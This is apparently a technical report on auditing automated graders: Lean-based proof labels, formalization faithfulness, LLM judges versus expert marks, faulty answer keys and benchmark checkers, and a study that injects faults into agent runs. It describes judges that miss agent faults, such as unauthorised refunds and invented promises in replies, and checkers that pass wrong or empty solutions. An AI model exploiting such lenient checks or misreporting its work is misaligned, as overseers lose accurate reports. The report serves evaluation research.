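1. A language model receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step has a sentence of prose and the Lean code that carries it out. The model sees no output from Lean, so it can't repair its mistakes.
2. Lean checks the formal steps in order.
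3. If they all pass, a second model confirms that the prose and the code state the same mathematics, and every prose step counts as correct.
4. If a step fails, the second model reads the error message and decides whether the fault lies in the mathematics or only in the code. It may try once to repair faulty code.
5. If the fault is mathematical, the steps before it count as correct. The failing step and all later ones count as incorrect.

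In one six-step proof, for example, step 5 was the unjustified claim that conjugating *x* by *y* leaves *x* unchanged, so steps 1 to 4 count as correct and steps 5 and 6 as incorrect.

This procedure and several filters yielded 10,634 proofs (6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect) from about 17,800 theorems. The proofs contain 152,005 steps labeled without human annotators.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 review a sample of the unfiltered proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labeled correct, but it found no error in 20 of 47 labeled incorrect. Many of these disputed labels came from coding problems, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction. In a second review, Claude judged the flagged step sound in 77% to 93% of such cases, depending on the type of problem. The researchers therefore removed every proof that first failed in one of these ways.

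Some labels were still wrong. In each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, Claude judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of these to correct mathematics whose Lean code had failed. Only the "correct" labels therefore look close to exact. An auditor could keep only those "incorrect" steps that Lean can refute with a counterexample, which would give a smaller but more reliable set, though the study did not try this.

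### Scores on the held-out proofs

LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 proofs kept out of training, half correct and half incorrect. A grader gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. The researchers tested four commercial models as LLM judges and trained several smaller verifiers. Two of these started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained one on LeanPRM and the other on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human step labels.

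During training, the main part of the reward for a faulty proof was the share of correct steps the verifier accepted times the share of wrong steps it rejected. In the conjugation example, a verifier that flags only step 6 accepts all four correct steps and rejects one of the two wrong ones, so it gets 1 × ½ = 0.5. A verifier that gives every step the same label gets 0 for this part.

The second column of scores below comes from IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-graded olympiad proofs that Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) released in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 50% corresponds to a J of 0.

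| Grader | LeanPRM-Bench: all steps right | IMO-GradingBench: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on LeanPRM | 74.7% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3% | 83.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3% | 81.8% |

The verifier trained on LeanPRM roughly matches the commercial models on LeanPRM-Bench but scores well below them on the expert-marked proofs. The same procedure and Claude models produced both its training data and LeanPRM-Bench, so it may have learned patterns specific to that procedure, including its labeling errors. Training on Lean's labels still improved results on the expert-marked proofs, more than training on PRM800K did.

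The commercial models' scores are also hard to interpret. If 13 in 30 of the proofs labelled incorrect in the benchmark were actually correct, a perfect grader would score only about 78%, which is close to what the best models achieved. This estimate is rough because the review covered only two classes of error, and Claude Opus 5, which conducted it, may have missed real mistakes.

In one set of runs, all four commercial models mislabeled the same 26 proofs. One of those proofs defined a new quantity at step 19 and stopped before its conclusion. The models accepted all 19 steps, but the benchmark counts the last step of an unfinished argument as incorrect. The proof is certainly incomplete, but marking its last step incorrect is a convention, so an auditor should score the verdict on the whole proof separately from the verdicts on its steps.

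### The faithfulness gap

Even a flawless formal proof can prove the wrong thing, because the formal statement may not mean the same thing as the prose, a problem called the faithfulness gap. Che and colleagues give the example of subtraction on the natural numbers, which stops at zero in Lean, so that 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1. The formal version of *n* − *m* + *m* = *n* is therefore false unless it assumes that *m* is at most *n*, but someone reading it as ordinary arithmetic would see nothing wrong.

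Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, found larger gaps when an agent translated a textbook into Lean. The book states one theorem for matrices of every size *n* × *n*, but the agent proved it only for *n* = 1 to 7. Elsewhere it added hypotheses that the book doesn't have, or kept only one of the three quantities in a definition. An LLM judge's verdicts matched those of two of the researchers on 18 of 20 translations. In each of the other two, the judge misunderstood a Mathlib convention and rejected a faithful translation.

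Such gaps are common. Che and colleagues cite a result from *Beyond Compilation* (2026), in which a GPT-5.2 agent translated 227 graduate-level statements. Lean could compile 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% were faithful. *Beyond Compilation* counts a translation as faithful if it compiles and two LLM judges each score it at least 9 out of 10, so the 57.7% figure also depends on graders.

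Keeping only the statements that a prover has proved can increase the share that are bad translations of the original problems. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applied an automatic faithfulness check to statements that a small model had proved in Lean. The check flagged 9.6% of those from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but 75% and 87.5% of those from the harder AIME exams of 2024 and 2025. The AIME figures rest on few statements, because the model proved under a fifth of the statements from those exams. The AIME rates are likely higher because a bad translation often makes a hard problem easy, so a weak prover succeeds mainly on the bad translations.

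### Detecting unfaithful statements

Che and colleagues tested how well an LLM judge detects the gap by asking Qwen3.5-122B whether formal statements matched their prose. It gave usable verdicts on 1,487 statements, and 84.5% of those verdicts were correct. It caught 87.2% of the unfaithful statements, for a false acceptance rate of 12.8%. The published counts imply that it also rejected about 20% of the faithful ones, which gives a J of about 0.68. The judge did worse on 143 graduate-level statements. It flagged 78 of them as unfaithful, but only 40 of those were.

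They also checked all 1,527 statements in their collection with a program that searched for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. It flagged 47 statements, 45 of which were already labeled unfaithful, a precision of 96%. Flagging unnecessary hypotheses as well raised the total to 85 and lowered the precision to 88%. The checks found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements, because most of the others were true and consistent but about the wrong thing. Giving the results to the LLM judge left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.0%.

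Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, combined three kinds of check and rejected a statement if it failed any of them:

- **Meaning:** An LLM judge compares the Lean statement with the prose. Separately, one model translates the Lean back into English and another compares the result with the original.
- **Numbers:** Where possible, a program evaluates the formula at sample points.
- **Vacuity:** A program replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, the hypotheses probably contradict each other, and a contradiction proves anything.

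Mei and Douglas report the share of accepted statements that were wrong. The table gives false acceptance and false rejection rates calculated from their counts, with J in brackets. The first set is mostly formulas from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a standard reference work. ProofNet contains undergraduate problems.

| Method | DLMF set | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
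| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 24.9% / 12.1% (0.63) | 22.6% / 3.3% (0.74) | 21.6% / 0.6% (0.78) |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 9.7% / 17.6% (0.73) | 9.4% / 11.4% (0.79) | 12.7% / 8.0% (0.79) |
| Combined checks | 1.7% / 45.1% (0.53) | 2.8% / 38.4% (0.59) | 6.9% / 14.7% (0.78) |

The combined checks let far fewer bad statements through, but they reject so many good ones that their J is no better than that of GPT-5.5 alone. They would be a poor choice for grading agents' work but suit building an answer key, because an auditor can safely discard good items but must keep bad ones out. The actual false rejection rate is also lower than the rate in the table, at least for Beyond Compilation, where expert reviewers found real defects in 61 of the rejected statements that the dataset labeled correct.

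GPT-5.5's verdicts also depended on how many statements it judged at once. Its false acceptances on the DLMF set rose from 28 to 45 out of 289 when Mei and Douglas put 16 statements into one prompt instead of submitting them one at a time.

Two of their cases show what the mechanical checks add. The first concerns the complex zeros of the Fresnel integral. The source lists the zeros in order of absolute value, but the Lean version added the hypothesis that their real parts increase along the list. No complete list can satisfy this, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, and so some zero always has a smaller real part than the first one listed. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory, which made the theorem vacuous. Every LLM judge accepted it, and only the vacuity check caught the problem.

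In the second case, the prose itself was false. It claimed that for any suitable function *f* there is one constant *C* such that, for every *m* and every *z* with |*z*| ≤ 1,

|1 − (the Taylor polynomial of *f* up to *z*ᵐ) / *f*(0)| ≤ *C*|*z*|ᵐ⁺¹.

For *f*(*z*) = *e*ᶻ and *m* = 1, the left side is |1 − (1 + *z*)| = |*z*|, so the claim requires |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|², or *C* ≥ 1/|*z*|. No constant can satisfy this as *z* approaches 0. The LLM judges correctly called the Lean version faithful, because it accurately copied the false claim. Only the numerical check flagged the claim. Whether the judges made a mistake depends on whether the auditor asked about the translation or the mathematics.

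### Proofs marked by experts

Much of the research on proof grading avoids formal text and compares graders with expert marks. This makes it possible to use proofs that nobody has formalized, but the markers make mistakes. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected human verdicts on 5,062 proofs written by language models. Two experts marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each expert errs independently at rate *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

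0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*², which gives *p* ≈ 5%.

A perfect grader would therefore match only about 95% of single expert verdicts. GPT-5 matched 90.8%, so expert mistakes could account for much of its apparent error. If experts tend to overlook the same subtle mistakes, their error rate is higher than 5%, and we can't detect this from the agreement figure.

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models solve 272 university-level problems. A team of 48 experts marked the proofs from 0 to 1, and seven LLM judges marked the same proofs. A mark of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. The false rejection rates for the last two judges below follow from the published pass rates and false acceptance rates.

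| Marker | Proofs passed | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | 0.23 |

All three judges erred mainly by passing bad proofs, but the direction of error varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were on average 0.36 above the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 below, apparently because it penalized writers for skipping routine steps, which the experts allowed. A stricter marking guide barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts, which was 0.67 instead of 0.69. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates may not apply to current models.

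In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues had more control over the mistakes. They took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should cost a chosen number of points, producing 48 solutions marked from 0 to 7. They knew where each proof went wrong, but its exact mark still required judgment. Two experts gave the same mark in 58% of cases and came within one point in 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement and larger differences count more heavily.

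The 14 LLM graders in the main comparison all stayed below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. Whether a grader was too generous or too harsh again depended on the model. In one comparison with both aids, Kimi-K2.5 gave an average of 2.24 points too many and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 1.35 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. Taking the most common mark from 16 attempts helped only slightly, which suggests that a grader tends to repeat the same mistakes.

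### Why average marks can agree when single verdicts do not

Correlation can make such graders look much better than they are. Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and marking guidelines and had it grade 14 models on IMO-ProofBench, which has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. Its average mark for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. But when they asked models to place individual proofs from IMO-GradingBench in one of four categories, the best model, OpenAI's o3, was right only 54.0% of the time.

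Part of the difference comes from the task, because the graders in the second test had no reference solution or guidelines. The rest comes from averaging. Suppose a grader's mark on one proof differs from the expert's by a random error with standard deviation *s*, and the models' true averages have a standard deviation of *d*. Over *n* proofs per model, the errors partly cancel, and the expected correlation is approximately

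*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + *s*²/*n*).

The expert averages on the basic problems had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points out of 7. With 30 proofs per model and an error of 2.5 points on each, *r* is 1.6 / √(1.6² + 2.5²/30), or about 0.96. A grader could therefore reach the published correlation and still often be wrong by two or three points on a single proof. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a root-mean-square error of 2.50 points in the study by Ospanov and colleagues, so errors of that size are realistic, though part of that error was consistent leniency.

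Consistent leniency doesn't lower a correlation, because adding a point to every mark leaves the ranking and spacing of the models unchanged. A matching pass rate can also mislead. In QEDBench, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate only because its false rejections offset many of its false acceptances. It passed about four in ten of the proofs that the experts failed.

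## Checking the answer key before the grader

An audit counts every disagreement between the grader and the answer key as the grader's mistake, which is fair only if the key is right. The last section showed how a formal statement can misstate its problem. Answer-comparing programs, unit tests, task scripts and plain reference answers also have faults. Even a correct key is of little use if a grader can guess the labels without judging the work.

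### How the key's errors become the grader's

If a random 5% of the key's labels are wrong, a grader that never errs will appear to err 5% of the time, just as a perfect grader would disagree with about 5% of the expert verdicts in the last section. The separate rates can look much worse, depending on how many of the runs are correct:

| Correct runs in 1,000 | Apparent false acceptances | Apparent false rejections | Apparent J |
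|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 of 500 (5%) | 25 of 500 (5%) | 0.90 |
| 900 | 45 of 140 (32%) | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 0.67 |

In the second row, the key marks 45 of the 900 correct runs as faulty. It correctly marks another 95 runs as faulty, so almost a third of the runs it marks as faulty are correct runs that the grader was right to pass.

If a grader errs at rate *g* and the answer key errs independently at rate *e*, the grader's apparent error rate is *g*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *g*). With a key that is wrong 5% of the time, a grader with a true error rate of 2% would appear to have an error rate of 6.8%. Checking a grader against the key can't reveal mistakes they share, and the same is true of checking it against human annotators.

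Cui, Huang and colleagues ran into this problem in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) when they tested a grader on 361 desktop computer tasks from the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. The grader's accuracy was 83.1% against the benchmark's scripts and 92.9% against human verdicts. The published figures imply that the scripts passed 56% of the runs and people passed about 65%. They also imply that the grader's false acceptance rate was about 31% against the scripts and 11% against the human verdicts. People make mistakes too, but Cui and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to scripts that marked successful runs as failures.

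### Checkers that reject equivalent answers

An auditor with a perfect table of chess endings still needs a program that can read the agent's move and recognize when "Nf3" and "g1f3" mean the same one. Mathematics benchmarks show how often programs fail at reading answers.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a final period. Any checker that rejects one of these rewrites is therefore wrong, and nobody has to adjudicate. Four widely used checkers, each tested only on the forms it is meant to handle, accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same library scored lowest, and they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the library's default configuration, so most of those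 failures should be easy to fix.

One checker also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of 1 in 10,000, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the correct number was 10,000 or higher. Its average false acceptance rate of 16% doesn't show this dependence on the size of the number.

Xin doesn't estimate how often models write answers in these forms. For real outputs, Gupta and Joshi cite *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2026), in which rule-based checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers on average and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. They also cite *TinyV* (2026), which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This figure can't be compared directly with the others because it is a share of rejected responses, while they are shares of correct answers.

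These faults can far outnumber wrong reference answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a human review of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as scored by the evaluation framework HELM. About 30 were invalid, of which roughly 28 had grading problems, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer in the key.

### Tests and scripts that check too little or too much

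The opposite error occurs when a test suite passes buggy code because it lacks a case that would expose the bug. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), the source of Gupta and Joshi's best-known figure, expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80-fold. The largest drops in measured pass rates were 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had.

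Stricter tests don't necessarily make a better answer key. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programs that passed the MBPP benchmark's original tests but failed an extended set. Only about half of the programs inspected were wrong.

Expert review doesn't remove every fault either. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and the screening discarded 68.3% overall. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder. A year later, *UTBoost* (2025) found that 26 of those 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

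Zhang and colleagues also audited the official checkers of several agent benchmarks by running solutions whose correctness they had established separately:

| Benchmark | What decides the verdict | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service | Final database, expected calls, required messages | 33 of 146 tasks accept a run that is slightly wrong; on 24 more, doing nothing passes the database check |
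| Agents' Last Exam | A program for each task | 27 of 82 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| DeepSWE, programming | Hand-written checks | 36 of 106 tasks give full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas, tool use | One LLM judge for all tasks | 72 of 500 tasks change verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |

The τ²-bench defects are easy to overlook because its checker never rejected a harmless variation, such as an extra read-only call. But on the 33 tasks in the first row, it caught on average only 53% of runs with one step missing or one argument slightly wrong. In Agents' Last Exam, one data-processing checker gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer", and another gave zero for standard syntax for a common job scheduler.

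Scripts can therefore be too strict or too lenient. OSWorld-Verified's errors were mostly good runs marked as failures, whereas leniency was the more common fault in the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues examined. An auditor can't assume which way a script errs and correct for it.

### Wrong reference answers

Sometimes the stored answer is wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same 2023 study reported errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reported errors in about 20% of the step labels in PRM800K, the human-labeled set that trained one of the proof verifiers in the last section.

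In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels by comparing 114 models' answers to nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. For each question they modeled the chance that a model agrees with the key as

P = *c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *θ* is the model's overall ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply agreement changes with ability. Agreement starts near *c* for weak models and approaches *d* for strong ones. They fitted the curve once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flagged the question if the second fit was better, because stronger models were then moving away from the key's answer.

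The method flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those it could test. It flagged under 1% of the questions whose answers come from GSM8K and the competition set MATH, but 14 of the 97 knowledge questions in JudgeBench, whose labels are meant to be objective. GPT-5.4, weighing several strong models' opinions, judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabeled or to have no single best answer. That check isn't independent, because strong models' disagreement with the key also triggers the flags. Strong models can agree on a tempting wrong answer, so Land and Bikel treat the flagged items as a queue for review.

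### Testing the key itself

In an exactly solved domain, the auditor can check the answer key by computing it twice with programs that share no code. In the earlier Nim example, retrograde analysis and the binary-sum rule should agree on all 336 positions. Comparing two chess solvers that use the same move generator is a weaker test, because both will repeat any mistake the generator makes about checkmate or stalemate.

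The comparison should record a missing verdict separately from a rejection. One of Xin's checkers gave no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers, though it correctly accepted the rest. If an audit counted crashes as rejections, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would seem to have caught them all. Asking a language model to write the second checker is also risky. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, the checkers that Zhang and colleagues generated with their own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

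The next test uses inputs whose correct verdicts the auditor already knows. Zhang and colleagues required the following before they trusted a τ²-bench task:

1. The reference solution passes, and doing nothing fails.
2. A solution with one missing step or slightly altered value fails.
3. A correct solution that differs harmlessly from the reference passes.
4. Deleting any one check from the official checker changes the verdict on at least one of these inputs.
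5. A person resolves every unexpected verdict.
6. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

Supposedly wrong inputs need checking too. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 solutions that the researchers had deliberately cut short or corrupted. Of those 44, 34 still met every requirement, so counting them all as false acceptances would overstate the error rate at 33%. *Noisy Data Is Destructive* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi survey, collected answers that its checker had marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct. A game solver avoids this problem because it can recompute the label after an input is changed.

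People should then review the disagreements between grader and key, along with a random sample of agreements, without seeing either verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used this design on a subset of 990 items. Reviewers who couldn't see the labels examined every item that at least one of two judges had apparently got wrong, plus a control sample that both had got right. Without the control sample, the review would miss errors that the judges share with the key. The review also has to cover both "correct" and "wrong" labels. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) uses confirmed mistakes in both to adjust the two error rates.

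Checking labels item by item can change the result considerably. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports a review of 311 items to separate its grader's errors from faults in the labels. After excluding two benchmarks that dominated the sample, it attributes only 35% of the remaining 169 items to grader error. Most of the others depended on interpretation, which should be rarer in a solved game.

A panel of language models is a poor substitute for the reviewers. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), one model confirmed 191 label errors in the test portion of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences. At least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38.

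The random sample also helps estimate an upper limit on the key's error rate. If 300 randomly chosen labels all turn out to be right, the error rate is probably below 1%, since a key with 1% wrong labels would pass that test only about 5% of the time. That is accurate enough to audit a grader that errs on 10% of items, but not one that errs on 1%.

### Labels that a grader can guess

Even with correct labels, a grader can get credit for skill it doesn't have. In the earlier Nim position, with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 6, all three winning moves take a single object, and only one of the 12 losing moves does. A grader that passed every move taking one object and failed the rest would be right about 14 of the 15 moves, for a J of 0.92, without working out which moves win. The auditor can add positions where that rule fails, such as piles of 1, 2 and 7, where the only winning move takes 4.

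Public test sets for judges have the same weakness. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The predictors had to pick which of two responses to the same prompt was labeled as preferred, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Label set | Labels reproduced from surface form |
|---|---|
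| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

The reported range of 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets describes only four of them, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings instead of pairs. The high figure for MT-Bench is also ambiguous, because the voters may have preferred length or better formatting for its own sake.

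RewardBench is a benchmark for reward models. Its designers tried to keep a preference for long responses from raising a model's score by requiring the preferred response in each pair to be no longer than the other. Chen and colleagues found that this reversed the length bias: the preferred response was longer in only 40.3% of the released pairs, so always choosing the shorter one is right 59.7% of the time.

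RM-Bench did better by writing responses in three styles and comparing them in every combination, so style is a weak clue to which response is correct. But some of these comparisons can put the label in doubt. Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the items they tested in its hardest chat subset, where a terse preferred response is paired with a detailed one containing a planted error. Some readers could reasonably prefer the detailed response despite the error. In a solved game, the auditor can vary the style just as freely without making the label doubtful.

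Even the order of the items can reveal their labels. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether rewording a prompt changes a judge's verdict, rotated its prompt templates in step with alternating correct and incorrect answers, so the template alone revealed whether an answer was correct. The paper found the fault by checking what a rule with no understanding would score.

Every audit should test whether the answer key can be predicted from superficial features. The auditor trains a predictor on length, formatting, item order and similar features, but withholds the board or the proof. All versions of an item must be in either the training data or the test data, or the predictor can score well by matching test items to versions it was trained on. If the predictor's J is 0.3 and the grader's is 0.35, the audit has shown very little about the grader's judgment.

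### Items that the grader has already seen

A grader can also do well because the test items were in its training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a case from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026). Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Wrong labels can reveal a grader's familiarity with a benchmark, since a capable grader has little other reason to agree with them. Land and Bikel found that the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference tasks, compared with 38% for its peers. The model may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Its training data isn't public, so we can't tell which happened or rule out a more innocent explanation.

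In exactly solved domains, an auditor can easily generate new items for each audit and keep them private until it is over. A program can draw random piles or chess endings, label them immediately, and discard any that match a published item, even if the piles are reordered or the board is reflected. The auditor can then compare the grader's error rates on published and new items of similar difficulty. If the grader does clearly better on the published items, the auditor should count only the new ones.

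## Building test cases from agents' runs with known faults

A checked answer key can label a single move or a final answer, but many graders must judge an agent's whole trajectory, which may contain one bad step among many good ones. To test such a grader, an auditor can insert one fault into a run known to be correct and compare the grader's verdicts on the two versions.

### Changing one step of a correct run

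The procedure has five steps:

1. Produce a run in which the answer key passes every step. A script can generate it, or the auditor can pick one of an agent's own runs.
2. Replace one step with a step that the key marks as wrong.
3. Replay the run from there in a fresh copy of the environment, so that every later observation is the environment's real response.
4. Label the new run again, to confirm that it contains the intended fault and no other.
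5. Keep the original as a control, and give the grader both runs separately with the same prompt.

In the earlier Nim position, with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 6, suppose the agent opens the clean run by taking one object from the pile of 5, which wins. The auditor changes the move to taking one from the pile of 6, which loses. A perfect opponent then takes two from the pile of 3 and leaves 1, 1, 5 and 5. The agent can't win from there, so none of its later moves can count as a second mistake. If the auditor had edited only the text of the move, the next observation would still show the piles from the clean run. A grader could then spot the contradiction without knowing which moves win.

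The same position also allows a harmless edit, because taking one object from the pile of 3 wins too. A run that opens that way and makes no later mistake should get the same verdict as the original. All three openings take a single object, so a judge can't tell them apart by the size of the move.

Replaying doesn't remove every trace of the edit. If the agent's explanation still mentions the pile of 5 after the auditor has changed the move, a grader can flag the mismatch between the explanation and the move instead of the mistake itself. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents' failures, rejects an injection method if a simple detector can use the traces it leaves to separate faulty runs from clean ones.

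The closest published work uses simulated workplaces whose rules a program can check, not solved games.

### The support-desk study

Mohammadi applied the procedure to the simulated support desk from the start of this report. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility, refund the exact authorised amount or escalate the case, and reply. A program generates requests in six scenarios, such as a full-price refund, an expired refund window or an order that belongs to someone else. The environment deliberately allows mistakes. It will refund an order without an eligibility check, as a real payment system might, and only a separate rule checker flags the error.

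A fixed six-step script, which Mohammadi calls the oracle, handles every request correctly, and an automatic test confirms this for each request. The judged set has 400 runs, with 100 clean runs from this script and 50 faulty runs of each of six types.

Mohammadi compared five judges. The first was the rule checker. The second and third both used Qwen2.5 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The second read only the request and reply, while the third read every step and was told to check each one. The fourth took the majority verdict from three runs of the third, and the fifth gave the third judge's prompt to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These models date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current judges.

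The table converts the results to the terms used here. The study's "recall" is specificity, and its "false alarms" are false rejections.

| Judge | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 33.3% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B, request and reply | 38.7% | 33% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 14B, every step | 14.3% | 0% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
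| Qwen 14B, every step, majority of three | 15.7% | 1% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama 8B, every step | 1.0% | 100% | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Paired discrimination is how often a judge flags faulty runs minus how often it flags the clean runs they came from. If the judge flags only the faulty run in *b* of *n* pairs and only the clean run in *c*, paired discrimination equals (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Pairs in which both runs get the same verdict add nothing to the numerator. The table covers 251 of the 300 faults because the judges had not scored the clean originals of the other 49.

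The Llama judge flagged 297 of the 300 faulty runs, a recall of 99%, so an auditor who tested it on faulty runs alone would have ranked it first. But it also flagged all 100 clean runs, which is why faulty runs need to be paired with clean ones.

### Why the reply-only judge seemed to catch hidden faults

Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged from the clean run. The reply-only judge still flagged 34% to 76% of runs with these faults.

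| Fault | Reply changed? | Reply-only judge: flagged (paired discrimination) | Step-by-step judge: flagged (paired discrimination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
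| Stops before acting | Yes | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |

For the first four types, the judge received the same text for a faulty run as for its clean original, and it gave identical verdicts on all 151 pairs with a judged original. The percentages reflect its tendency to flag refunds. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund but only 10 of the 66 that ended in an escalation. Mohammadi placed two of the faults, skipping the eligibility check and refunding the wrong amount, only in refund cases, so the judge flagged them at high rates. Mohammadi spread the other two hidden faults over all six scenarios, and the judge flagged them at a rate of 34%, close to its 33% rate on clean runs.

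Separating the faults by their effect doesn't solve the problem. Pairing lowers the judge's flag rate from 0.84 to 0.39 for faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing action, and from 0.45 to 0.05 for faults that left the outcome intact. The two fault types that change the reply account for all of what remains, so the higher rate for serious faults doesn't show that the judge responds to how serious a fault is.

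When Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt on newer serving software, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the four hidden types, and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

### Seeing the steps and checking them

The step-by-step judge had more information and a different instruction. To separate the effects of these two differences, Mohammadi published predictions and then ran all four combinations of information and instruction on the newer software. This time, the original run for each of the 300 faults had also been judged.

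| What the judge read | What it had to do | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.49 | 16% |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0% |

The judge could not catch any hidden fault without seeing the steps, whatever its instruction. The instruction still affected the results when the judge had every step. When told only to judge the reply, it caught all the unauthorised refunds but just 6 of the 50 runs that looked up the order twice.

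Neither change made the judge check the reply against the evidence. In the main comparison, the step-by-step judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises, even though its explanations discussed the reply in 39 of those cases. One reply told the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription, which nothing in the run mentions. The judge approved all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. The 50 promises used only four different sentences. The judge caught the sentence about an invented voucher all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 appearances, so this part of the test is closer to four independent cases than to 50.

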